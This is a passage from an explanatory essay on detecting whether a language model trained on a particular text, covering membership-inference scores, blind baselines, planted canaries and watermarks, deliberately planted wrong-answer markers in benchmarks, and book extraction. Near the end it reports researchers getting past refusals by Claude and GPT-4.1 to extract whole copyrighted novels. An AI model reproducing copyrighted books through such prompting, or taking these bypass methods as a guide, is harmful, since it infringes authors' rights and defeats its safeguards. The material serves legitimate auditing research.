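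The method depends heavily on the prefixes. On the open model Pythia-6.9B, swapping one of the seven passages in each prefix for one from the other group lowered the AUC from 0.848 to 0.798 and the TPR from 28% to 16%. Swapping three of the seven made the method no better than guessing. Correctly labelled prefixes from the wrong domain, computer code, gave an AUC of 0.565.

The novelist, as an outsider, doesn't know which other novels the developer used, and this is a serious obstacle. Niu and colleagues suggest choosing texts that were very likely in the training data, or generating substitutes. To generate substitutes, the tester writes the openings of descriptions of major events and has the target model finish them, on the theory that its completions resemble what it learned. The test reached an AUC of 0.753 with these substitutes. But substitutes have to resemble the text being tested,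 and descriptions of news events are very different from a novel.

### Guessing membership without the model

The larger doubt concerns the benchmark. To measure a TPR on a closed model, researchers need texts that were certainly in the training data and texts that were not, and they usually select them by date. The original WikiMIA took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The training data of any model trained between those dates should include the first group and cannot include the second.

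But the two groups also differ in what they are about. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) sorted WikiMIA's passages without consulting any model. They first labeled a passage a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later, which caught 52.3% of the members at a 5% false positive rate. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a passage and not their order, on 80% of the passages. It caught 94.7% of the members in the rest. The best published attack, which did consult a model, had caught 43.2%.

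Das and colleagues found the same pattern in all eight datasets they examined. One of these, BookMIA, is close to the novelist's case. Its members come from Books3, and its non-members come from books first published in 2023 or later. The best attack on GPT-3 had an AUC of 0.880, while a bag-of-words classifier that did not use GPT-3 had an AUC of 0.914. Some of the classifier's success came from character names and authors' habits. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books together in either the training or the test set, its AUC was still 0.803. Word use can differ even between adjacent months. In arXiv papers, the terms "GPT-4" and "iccvfinalcopy" (a marker from a computer-vision conference's template) were about 25 times as common in March 2023 as in February, because GPT-4 came out and the conference had its deadline that month.

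If a blind baseline succeeds, the attack may still be using information from the model, but its score is no longer evidence of that. Even a model that never trained on Wikipedia would predict a passage about 2016 better than one about 2025, because its training data would have covered the events of 2016 in news stories and other sources.

WikiMIA-25 has the same design, with a wider gap between the dates of its members and non-members. Yi and Li took the members from events added to Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016 and the non-members from events between March and September 2025. Neither they nor Niu and colleagues report a blind baseline for it, and there appears to be no published one. The closest evidence comes from its predecessor, WikiMIA-24, on which Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, ran a blind classifier and got an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.998 for the best published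 attack. There is little reason to expect WikiMIA-25 to be harder for a blind classifier. They also found the problem in tests of image models. On one dataset whose non-members were AI-generated pictures, a blind classifier scored 0.999, while the best attack had scored 0.840.

The prefixes are another reason for suspicion. Most of WPMIA's success on WikiMIA comes from them. Its AUC on 32-word passages was 0.848 with both prefixes and 0.588 without them. On MIMIR, a benchmark whose members and non-members come from the same period, ReCaLL with its prefix did no better than plain loss on Pythia-6.9B (0.732 against 0.744). When Yi and Li used Wikipedia passages from MIMIR as prefixes instead of WikiMIA's own non-members, SimMIA's AUC on 32-word WikiMIA passages fell from 0.701 to 0.513.

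One explanation, still a conjecture, is that seven passages about recent events push the model's predictions towards recent events, so the score measures how well the target fits that period. Rerunning WPMIA on date-matched passages would test this. A blind baseline on WikiMIA-25 would be easy to run because it needs no queries.

Anyone who builds a test should run a blind baseline before paying for queries:

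1. Gather passages of known status that match the text under test in genre, length and period.
2. Keep all the passages by one author, or from one book, on the same side of the split between training and testing.
3. Train a bag-of-words classifier on 80% of the passages, test it on the remaining 20%, and rotate until it has scored every passage.
4. Compare its AUC with 0.5. With 100 passages on each side the standard error is about 0.04, so a result of 0.60 is a clear warning and 0.54 is inconclusive.
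5. If the classifier does better than chance, fix the selection of passages and start again. If it doesn't, query the model and report both results.

Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. Das and colleagues found that groups researchers had carefully matched on average could still differ in their most unusual items, which are the ones that matter at a low false positive rate.

### What the scores achieve on clean comparisons

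A cleaner comparison is possible with models whose developers publish the training data, its order and saved copies of the model from partway through training. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a saved copy of each Pythia model from late in its first pass through the data. They counted texts before that point as members and texts after it as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data before training, only chance decided which texts fell in each group. Four kinds of blind classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

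Six standard attacks, including loss, zlib, Min-K% and ReCaLL, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The standard error was about 0.013, so none was significantly better than guessing. One attack reached a TPR of 2.5% at a 1% FPR on the smallest model, but the advantage shrank on larger ones. ReCaLL, which had done very well on WikiMIA, never had an AUC above 0.498.

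Duan and colleagues had reported similar results for Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using the official split between training and test data. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 in any domain except computer code. They attributed this partly to the fact that models usually make only one pass over their training data. In tests on models that had made several passes, the attacks worked better with each extra pass.

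These models are small by current standards, and all six attacks in CheckMIABench need more than the model's text output. WPMIA might do better on a clean split, but its probability estimates from ten samples are unlikely to reveal more than the exact probabilities would.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence. It tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, and matched members to non-members on text quality, date and vocabulary where possible. A blind classifier, which doesn't use the model, averaged an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The best attack that needed no labelled examples was zlib, one of the oldest, which averaged 0.68. Zlib scored only 0.59 on the general material used in the first stage of training, the category a novel belongs to. It scored 0.78 on material from the middle stage,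 where curated maths problems were much easier to detect than anything else. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, the AUCs of the unsupervised attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

The zlib score was 0.59 on general material there but about 0.50 on CheckMIABench. The models and data differ, but the gap may also be partly due to filtering. Shi and colleagues excluded any candidate non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. This makes the labels more reliable, but the remaining non-members are less like the training data than typical unseen text is. Blind classifiers can sometimes detect this kind of selection. Wang and colleagues cite a bag-of-words classifier that reached AUCs of up to 0.86 on parts of MIMIR, which also filters non-members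 for overlap. Shi and colleagues' blind score of 0.50 is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't rule out differences that single words don't reveal.

### Texts that are partly in the training data

Overlapping texts are excluded because membership is often a matter of degree. People quote and copy one another, and some phrases are standard. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in unseen texts also appeared somewhere in the training data of the Pythia models. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for computer code.

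To test the effect of overlap, Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members with an overlap of 20% or less. For Wikipedia, the AUC of the loss score rose from 0.516 to 0.666. For medical papers, the AUC of Min-K% rose from 0.512 to 0.792. They warn against treating these higher scores as an improvement, because the filtering makes members and non-members differ in a new way. They also think low overlap helps explain the success of tests that separate texts by date. Wikipedia articles created after August 2023 had an average overlap of only 13.9%.

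The MIMIR results above need the same caution because both text-only groups used a version of the benchmark that filters out overlapping non-members. So WPMIA's average AUC of 0.731 for Pythia-6.9B did not come from a clean split.

Near-duplicates of training texts cause the opposite error, because they count as members but the scores fail to identify them. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token with a random one in passages from the training data, then scored the altered passages. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, the reference score flagged fewer than 1% of the altered passages, and the loss score flagged none. A random token is more disruptive than a typical scanning error, so this result overstates the effect of errors in a pirated scan. Still, the novelist's expert should choose carefully which text to score, because if the developer trained on a pirated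 scan, the published edition differs from it in hundreds of places. The expert could score short passages from both versions, but should decide which version to use before seeing the results. Picking the higher-scoring version of each passage would inflate the FPR.

The novel probably overlaps little with other texts. A few dozen reviews quote a few dozen of its sentences, which a sensible tester would leave out. The rest is less likely to appear elsewhere than the wording of an encyclopedia article, so an obscure novel is a somewhat better candidate for this kind of test than the benchmarks suggest. It is still a poor candidate if it appeared only once in the training data.

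### Training reference models

The results on clean splits may reflect weak attacks, and a stronger one might find a signal. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this with LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

LiRA directly estimates how a model behaves when it has and hasn't trained on a given text. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so about half the models train on any given text. The attacker records each model's loss on the text, which gives one distribution of losses for models that trained on it and another for models that didn't. The attacker then measures the target model's loss on the text and compares how likely that loss is under each distribution. This accounts for how hard the text is to predict, because the comparison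 is always between models of the same kind on the same text.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 of them as reference models in each attack. The attack clearly beat chance, but for models trained for one pass over their data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend by size. The billion-parameter model was among the hardest to attack, at 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeating the training data made more difference, since the AUC for a model with 44 million parameters was 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much.

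So there is a signal, and attacks that use less computation fail to find it partly because they are weak. But even the strong attack rarely identifies a single text with confidence under ordinary training conditions, and it is too expensive for an outsider. Each reference model for the billion-parameter target was trained on about 20 billion tokens, so the 128 models together processed about 2.6 trillion. The same models can be used to test every text in the pool, but they have to match the target's design and training procedure. For a commercial model, an outsider knows neither and could not afford to train even one reference model. The novelist would need the developer's cooperation, and the developer could simply search its training data instead.

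Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily LiRA detected a text and how easily they could extract it. Failure on either a membership test or an extraction test is therefore not a good reason to skip the other.

### Why the false-positive rate for one text is unknown

Even a much better score would leave a difficulty that Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, consider fatal for its use as proof. To persuade a judge, the novelist has to show that the result would be unlikely if the developer had not trained on the novel. In statistical terms, that "if" is the null hypothesis, and the FPR for this particular book is

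FPR = P(the test calls the novel a member | the model trained without the novel)

The probability of a false alarm is defined over repeated training runs. To estimate it, someone would have to retrain the model repeatedly on the same data without the novel and count how often the test raised a false alarm. LiRA does this with small models. Nobody outside the company can do it with a commercial model, and few companies would want to pay for it.

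Testers instead measure how often the test flags other texts known not to be in the training data. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how far this measured false positive rate (FPR) can be from the real FPR for the text in question. Suppose that, because of randomness in training, models that never trained on the novel assign it a loss of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, while every other unseen text always gets 1. The test flags anything below 0.5. It never flags the other texts, so the measured FPR is zero, but the real FPR for the novel is 50%.

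The example is artificial, but an author's book may well differ from the control texts in ways that affect its score. Testers have tried to find better controls, and Zhang and colleagues object to each approach:

- Texts from just before and just after the date when the developer stopped collecting data are more alike. But this can only work for texts published around that date, which rules out a novel from 2014. Developers' stated dates are also unreliable, and the developer may have collected a given source long before the stated date.
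- An author's unpublished drafts are certain non-members in the same voice. But a final version is usually more polished than its drafts. Publication also changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still find "Harry Potter" far more probable, because it trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles.

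The second objection is weaker for an obscure book, because a model can learn the heroine's name from a few dozen reviews but hardly the wording of page 212. The difference in polish is still a valid objection for a developer's lawyer to raise.

Which error rate matters depends on the purpose of the test. A benchmark maker who wants to drop suspicious questions from a set of 1,000 can tolerate some mistakes and cares about the average error rate over many texts, which well-matched controls can estimate. Accusing a developer of training on one particular book requires the error rate for that book. An expert can honestly say that a novel scored higher than 97 of 100 similar unseen books, but not that the test had only a 4% chance of raising a false alarm. The 4% comes from the novel's rank, fourth among 101 books, and would hold only if the novel had been chosen at random from those books before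 any of them could reach the developer.

Zhang and colleagues accept exceptions that meet that condition. An author can plant a random string (a canary) or a statistical watermark in a text before publishing it, which makes the comparison random by design. An author can also extract a long passage that a model would practically never produce by accident. The novel was published in 2014, so the novelist can now use only extraction for the text as published.

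### From a flag to a probability

Suppose that WPMIA's average figures are right and apply to the novel, and that the test flags it. How likely is it that the novel was in the training data?

The TPR divided by the FPR is 42/5, or 8.4. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by this number, whatever they were before. If half of the candidate texts are members, the odds go from 1 to 8.4, which is a probability of 89%. If one in a hundred is a member, the odds go from 1/99 to 8.4/99, which is a probability of about 8%. The next table adds a case between these two and repeats the calculation for an FPR of 10%, which the sample is too small to rule out.

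| Share of candidates that are members | Probability after a flag, FPR 5% | Probability after a flag, FPR 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 81% |
| 10% | 48% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% | 4% |

If the test does no better than chance, as on the clean splits, a flag does not change any of these shares.

A negative result is also weak evidence. WPMIA fails to flag 58% of members and 95% of non-members, so a negative result multiplies the odds of membership by 58/95, or about 0.61. A text with a 50% chance of membership before the test still has a 38% chance after a negative result.

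Research benchmarks nearly always contain equal numbers of members and non-members, which corresponds to the row of the table where a test looks most accurate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) evaluates LiRA, a strong attack, with realistic thresholds and a small share of members. Under these conditions, the proportion of LiRA's flags that were correct fell from nearly perfect to much lower for models trained without overfitting. The scores still ranked texts well enough to help a tester decide which to investigate first.

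The starting share has to come from outside the test, and it may be the most valuable evidence the novelist has. If the pirated copy is in a collection that the developer has admitted using, the probability of membership is already high and a flag adds little. If nobody knows where the developer got its books, two experts can agree on every query and score but still give the court very different probabilities of membership, 89% if they start from 50% and 8% if they start from 1%.

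## Testing whether a whole collection was used, with controls built in

An owner who plants something random in a text before publishing it can calculate a test's false-positive rate exactly, without retraining the model or finding matching control texts.

Suppose the novelist is about to publish a sequel. They generate 1,000 meaningless codes, draw one at random, hide it in the ebook and leave the other 999 with a notary. When a new model comes out, an expert measures the probability it assigns to each code. If the published code ranks first, the p-value is 0.001, which means a result at least this extreme would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring if the developer had not trained on the book.

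If the model did not train on the sequel, the draw cannot have affected the model. Each of the 1,000 codes is then equally likely to be the published one, whatever probabilities the model assigns to them. As Zhang and colleagues show, a tester who calls the book a member whenever its code ranks in the top k of N has a false positive rate of at most k/N. Training may by chance have made one code unusually probable, but the novelist had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing that code.

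The guarantee holds only if the draw is truly random and affects nothing else in the training data. The heroine's name can't be chosen this way, because reviewers would repeat it and their reviews could also be in the training data.

The probability that the developer used a book depends on the starting odds and the TPR as well as the p-value, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean a 99.9% chance of use. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) wrongly describes the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model did not train on a benchmark. If the test catches half of the members, a first place multiplies the odds of membership by 0.5/0.001, or 500, which raises a book's probability from 1% to about 83%. If the test catches only one in 100, the odds rise by a factor of 10, and the probability goes from 1% to about 9%.

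### The order of a benchmark's questions

Benchmark makers sometimes supply the random draw without planning to. If the questions in a published file are in random order, a model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other. A model that did train on it may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test:

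1. Divide the file into about 50 blocks of consecutive questions.
2. Measure the log-probability of each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each block about 50 times and average the log-probabilities.
4. Subtract the average from the published order's value, and use a t-test to check whether the differences are above zero on average.

A simpler version ranks the published order of the whole file against shuffled ones, as with the codes. With 100 shuffles, its p-value cannot fall below 1/101. The block version can reach far lower p-values with less computation, although its error rate is approximate.

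Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten benchmarks. The test did not detect the three benchmarks that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. The seven that appeared at least ten times all had p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In a second experiment, the threshold for detection was around four copies.

They also tested five open models on eight public benchmarks. Apart from weak signs for MMLU, the only positive result was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. That result is weak evidence, because they ran 38 tests and the probability of at least one reaching 0.001 by chance is about 4%.

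The questions in a file may also not be in random order. To check, Oren and colleagues ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers, and on GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files on at least one of these models, so they excluded those files. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to open models with 7 billion parameters and flagged several multilingual benchmarks. The test's error rate is valid for those benchmarks only if their makers published the questions in random order, which an outsider can rarely confirm.

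The test finds nothing if the developer shuffled the questions before training. It also requires the probability of text that the tester supplies. Getting that one token at a time, for 1,000 questions of 50 tokens in 52 orders, would take 2.6 million requests. The test also doesn't suit a novel, because chapter two has to follow chapter one.

### Comparing published text with drafts

Dataset inference adds up weak hints from many passages. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, describe it using an author who has kept unpublished drafts:

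1. Collect passages from the published book and from drafts that nobody else has seen. Split each group in half.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every passage, including loss, zlib and Min-K%.
3. On the first halves, fit a linear model that combines the scores to separate published passages from drafts.
4. Apply it to the second halves, and use a t-test to check whether the published passages look more like members.

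The method uses a linear model because no single score worked on every kind of text. Maini and colleagues tested it on Pythia and the 20 parts of its training data. With 1,000 passages, they got p-values below 0.1 for every part, and often far lower. For more than half of the parts, about 100 passages were enough. When they compared two groups of unseen passages, the p-value never fell below 0.1. This is encouraging, but finding no false alarms in 20 comparisons is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%, and 0.1 is a lenient threshold for an accusation.

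In these experiments, members and non-members came from the same sources. But an author's drafts differ from the published text in other ways, such as polish, and averaging over many passages makes those differences easier to detect, along with any trace of training. With 1,000 passages on each side, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.01, and a difference of 0.2 gives about 0.000004. An editor could produce a difference that large by removing some clumsy sentences. Step 3 would detect it, because the linear model learns whatever separates the two groups.

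Differences in date can distort a score in the same way. Maini and colleagues found that Min-K% scores from Pythia separated older Wikipedia passages from newer ones with an AUC of about 0.7, although Pythia had trained on neither. Machine-written paraphrases are also poor substitutes for drafts. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) found that a bag-of-words classifier could tell originals from paraphrases with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five benchmarks.

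The novelist's expert could run the same comparison on an open model whose public training data does not contain the novel. If the comparison still suggests that the published text was in the training data, the drafts are unsuitable controls. If it doesn't, that supports using the drafts but doesn't prove they are suitable, since the two models may respond differently to polished prose.

Dataset inference also needs log-probabilities, which Maini and colleagues suggest a court or another trusted party could obtain. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) offers a version that needs only the model's text output, but it can fail if the developer used less than half of the collection.

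### How often a planted string must appear

A random code gives the test a valid error rate even if the model hasn't memorized it, but whether the test detects anything depends on how often the code appears in the training data.

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added one random string to many documents and compared the model's loss on it with its loss on other random strings. In small models, detection improved as the number of documents increased, up to about 200. Longer strings also helped, because a loss averaged over more tokens varies less by chance.

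Evidence from a large model comes from BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its training data contained hashes, which are long, random-looking strings that software computes from files. BLOOM's loss reliably distinguished hashes that occurred at least 90 times from fresh random strings. One 128-character hash was detectable after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100. Repetition within one document seemed to help detection less than repetition across documents.

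In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) got much weaker results with a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted nonsense passages, or "copyright traps", into public-domain books. The table gives the AUC of their best score, which compares the model's loss with another model's.

| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
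|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

A 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, about as much text as an average book in the experiment. Even with that much repetition and two passes through the data, the AUC was only 0.748. BLOOM is over 100 times larger than this model and was trained on about a ninth as much text, which probably explains much of the difference. Current commercial models are also large, but their training data is far larger than BLOOM's, so neither figure applies directly to them.

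A novelist cannot put 1,000 copies of a nonsense passage in a book, but a news site could spread them over thousands of articles, hidden in the code of its pages. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler of the type used for Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, collected text hidden this way.

Developers may remove traps while cleaning their data. Deduplication deletes repeated text, but according to Meeus and colleagues, most developers delete only repeated documents, because finding repeated passages takes much more computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps whose copies differ slightly, so that passage-level deduplication is less likely to catch them. Filters for odd text did not affect the traps of Meeus and colleagues, which imitate human writing. A string of random symbols is easier to filter out, and a developer who knows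 about the traps can search for either kind.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing random letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. Readers don't notice, but a model receives different tokens, so the method is unsuitable for benchmarks. Rastogi and colleagues found that the substitutions cut Llama 3 8B's score on the TriviaQA benchmark from 69% to 44%.

### Publishing one of several versions

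STAMP, a method from Rastogi and colleagues, marks the wording of the text itself. The owner has a language model rewrite each document several times, publishes one version and keeps the others private. A tester later checks whether the suspect model assigns a higher probability to the published version than to the private ones, on average across the documents.

Each version carries a different watermark, a statistical pattern in its choice of words. Before generating each token, the rewriting software uses a secret key and the preceding text to mark part of the vocabulary as "green", then slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. The watermarks make the versions easier to tell apart and lowered the p-values by a factor of 18 to more than 200.

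Rastogi and colleagues tested STAMP by further training the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy of each of four benchmarks. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. STAMP's p-values ranged from 0.000007 to 0.0007, while ordinary membership scores did no better than chance. About 600 questions were enough for STAMP to detect a benchmark.

Those p-values may be too small. Rastogi and colleagues drew the public version once per benchmark, and with five private versions, that draw alone can't support a p-value below 1/6. Any lower value depends on a t-test that treats the documents as independent. That assumption fails if one key happens to favour words to which the model assigns high probability, because every document with that key then gets a better score. Rastogi and colleagues found no false positives in their own checks, but Huang, Chaudhuri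 and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, report that STAMP's false positive rate can exceed its stated level.

Drawing separately for each document solves this. The novelist could write 600 sentences of the sequel in two versions and toss a coin for each to decide which version to publish. If the model assigns the higher probability to the published version in 340 of the 600 pairs, the p-value is about 0.0006. The p-value is valid even if one version of a sentence is better written, because the coin was equally likely to choose the other one. The expert should leave out sentences that reviewers have quoted.

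### Designs that need only text

Most of these tests need the probability that the model assigns to supplied text, but the coin-toss design can work without it. The expert can show the model both versions in random order and ask which one is in the book. The error rate is still exact, but a model that trained on the book only once may do no better than chance.

Benchmark makers have a stronger option, because they can teach a model wrong answers. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, use the following steps:

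1. Write eight short phrases, such as a reminder to trust one's intuition, and draw a random answer letter for each.
2. Attach the phrases to about a tenth of the questions, and mark the drawn letters as the correct answers.
3. After release, ask the suspect model these questions and note the letter it gives most often for each phrase.
4. Count how many of the eight letters match.

With ten answer options, a model that did not train on the file has a 1 in 10 chance of matching each letter. The FPR for each threshold follows from the binomial distribution:

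| Matches required, out of 8 | FPR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 0.00007% |

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a marked version of part of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. After one pass, every model matched at least seven letters, while none had matched more than one before training. With a single phrase, two of the five untrained models matched by accident, so the method uses several phrases.

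In the main experiment, the models trained only on the marked benchmark, which exposed them to it much more than a commercial training run would. A developer could also spot the phrases and delete the questions containing them.

Huang and colleagues plant a subtler signal. They draw 250 pairs of common words at random and have GPT-5 edit the benchmark so that the two words in a pair appear in the same question more often. Later, they ask the suspect model to write questions and test whether the drawn pairs appear together more often than other pairs. This test gives an exact p-value because the pairs were drawn at random.

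They fine-tuned four open models on three benchmarks, using five sets of pairs for each combination. At a 5% false positive rate, the test detected the watermark in 58 of the 60 runs. It used 20,000 generated questions per run, although 5,000 were enough in a test on Llama 3 8B. At 200 output tokens each, 20,000 answers would cost about $40 on GPT-6.1 Sol at its launch prices, so this is one of the cheaper tests to run on a commercial model.

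The signal weakened when Huang and colleagues diluted the benchmark with other text. When the benchmark made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning data, they still detected it in all four models. At 0.7%, they detected it only in the two larger models, which have 8 and 9 billion parameters. They did not test pre-training, the main stage of training, where a benchmark would be a far smaller share of the data.

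An owner can also plant invented facts and check for them with ordinary questions, as *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes. These facts look like normal prose, so filters are less likely to remove them. The novelist could draw a minor character's birthplace from a list of 1,000 villages, then ask the model to choose from the list. A correct choice has a p-value of 0.001 if no reviewer has mentioned the village.

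For a company that uses an AI service, the collection at risk may be its own uploaded files. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an audit that tests whether the provider later trains its model on such private documents, and not just on the questions, answers and feedback. The auditor opens ordinary accounts, uploads realistic documents that contain a marker, and asks questions that make the service retrieve them.

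### Training on another model's watermarked text

If an AI company watermarks its chatbot's output, a second model trained on that output may pick up the pattern. Checking for the pattern tests whether the chatbot's text was used, while tests of whether one model derives from another look for reused weights. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected watermarked text with high confidence when it made up as little as 5% of the training text.

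With text-only access, the tester needs the secret key and a large sample of the second model's writing. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each position. In 10,000 tokens, the share of green tokens expected by chance is 50%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. A share of 51.5% would have a p-value of about 0.001. Repeated phrases would count the same evidence twice, so the tester should leave them out.

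Log-probabilities make this test much stronger. When Huang and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B, the p-values were below 10⁻⁷ on all three benchmarks with log-probabilities, but between 0.06 and 0.41 with generated text alone. The text-only version detected use of the collection in 10 of their 60 runs. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) presents a text-only method that concentrates on positions where many different words could follow. It detected use in 36 of the 60 runs in Huang and colleagues' comparison. If each dataset has its own key, the method can also identify which of several datasets a developer used for fine-tuning.

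Even a strong result does not show that the second company queried the first company's chatbot. Customers post chatbot output online, and the second company may have collected it from there.

### Collections with nothing planted

Most owners published their work without planting a random code in it, and they cannot add one to copies already published. The novelist could put a code in a new edition, but that would test only whether later models trained on that edition, and would not detect a developer that used the pirated copy of the original.

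Makers of existing benchmarks can write new questions in the same style and compare scores. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* cites a 2024 remake of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on which many models scored significantly lower than on the original. Such a drop suggests contamination, but the new questions may be harder, so the comparison has no exact error rate.

Some collections contain random strings by accident, as the hashes in BLOOM's training data show. The owner of a software forum or code archive could look for long hashes or identifiers in its old pages and rank them against new random strings of the same format. Each string must appear nowhere else, because a hash that is common in error messages shows only that it was somewhere in the training data. A novel is unlikely to contain such a string, so for the 2014 book the novelist has to test whether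 the model can reproduce the text itself.

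## Extracting training text and deciding whether it was memorized

The most direct way to test whether a model holds a text is to give it the start of a passage and compare what it writes next with the original. Researchers and developers usually take 100 tokens from a text, prompt the model with the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50, which come to about 37 words. The novelist's expert could proceed like this:

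1. Choose passages before querying the model, and skip any sentence that a review quotes.
2. Turn search off, send the first 50 tokens of a passage and ask the model to continue it exactly.
3. Compare the reply with the next 50 tokens of the book, either word for word or with a small tolerance fixed in advance.
4. Repeat a set number of times, and record refusals and filtered replies separately from wrong continuations.
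5. Do the same with similar passages that the model cannot have seen.

A successful extraction is stronger evidence than a high membership score. If the match is too long and too exact for general predictability to explain, the text was in the training data and the weights still encode it. Most of the difficulty is in ruling out predictability, and many published studies skip step 5.

### From GPT-2 to whole novels

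In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted training text from OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized and confirmed that 604 of them repeated training data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT. They could not see OpenAI's data, so they counted an output only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). In that paper, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered whole novels.

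With an image model, a caption takes the place of the opening words. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 images that appeared especially often in the training data of Stable Diffusion. They generated 500 pictures from each caption and found near-copies of about 100 of the originals, which is about three in 10,000 even among heavily repeated images.

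### Four commercial models and thirteen books

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, with text-only access. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. They mostly chose books that earlier research had found the open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so their results show what is possible but are weak evidence about a typical book.

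Ahmed and colleagues ran the test in two phases. In the first, they gave the model part of the book's opening sentence or two and asked it to continue exactly. This phase succeeded if one unbroken run of words in the reply matched at least 60% of the text they had held back. In the second, they repeatedly asked the model to carry on, stopping when it refused, when its reply marked the end of the book, or when they reached a fixed number of requests. They supplied no more of the book, so any later match had to come from the model. Gemini and Grok complied without resistance, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get past those refusals.

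Comparing an output of this length with a book takes some care, because a single dropped sentence shifts everything after it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore defined a measure called near-verbatim recall:

1. Find the runs of words that match in the output and the book, in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs that are at most two words apart in both texts, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
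3. Join the remaining neighbours that are at most ten words apart, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words that are left and divide by the length of the book.

Suppose a 2,000-word chapter contains matching runs of 45, 30 and 40 words, with one stray word between the first two and six between the second and third. A run of 35 matching words follows a page later. Step 2 joins the first two runs into a block of 75 words. Step 3 adds the third run, making 115, and discards the isolated run of 35. The recall is 115/2,000, or about 6%. The model may have memorized the isolated run too, but Ahmed and colleagues preferred missing some extraction to counting coincidences.

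The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with one run per model. The cost covers the second phase only.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

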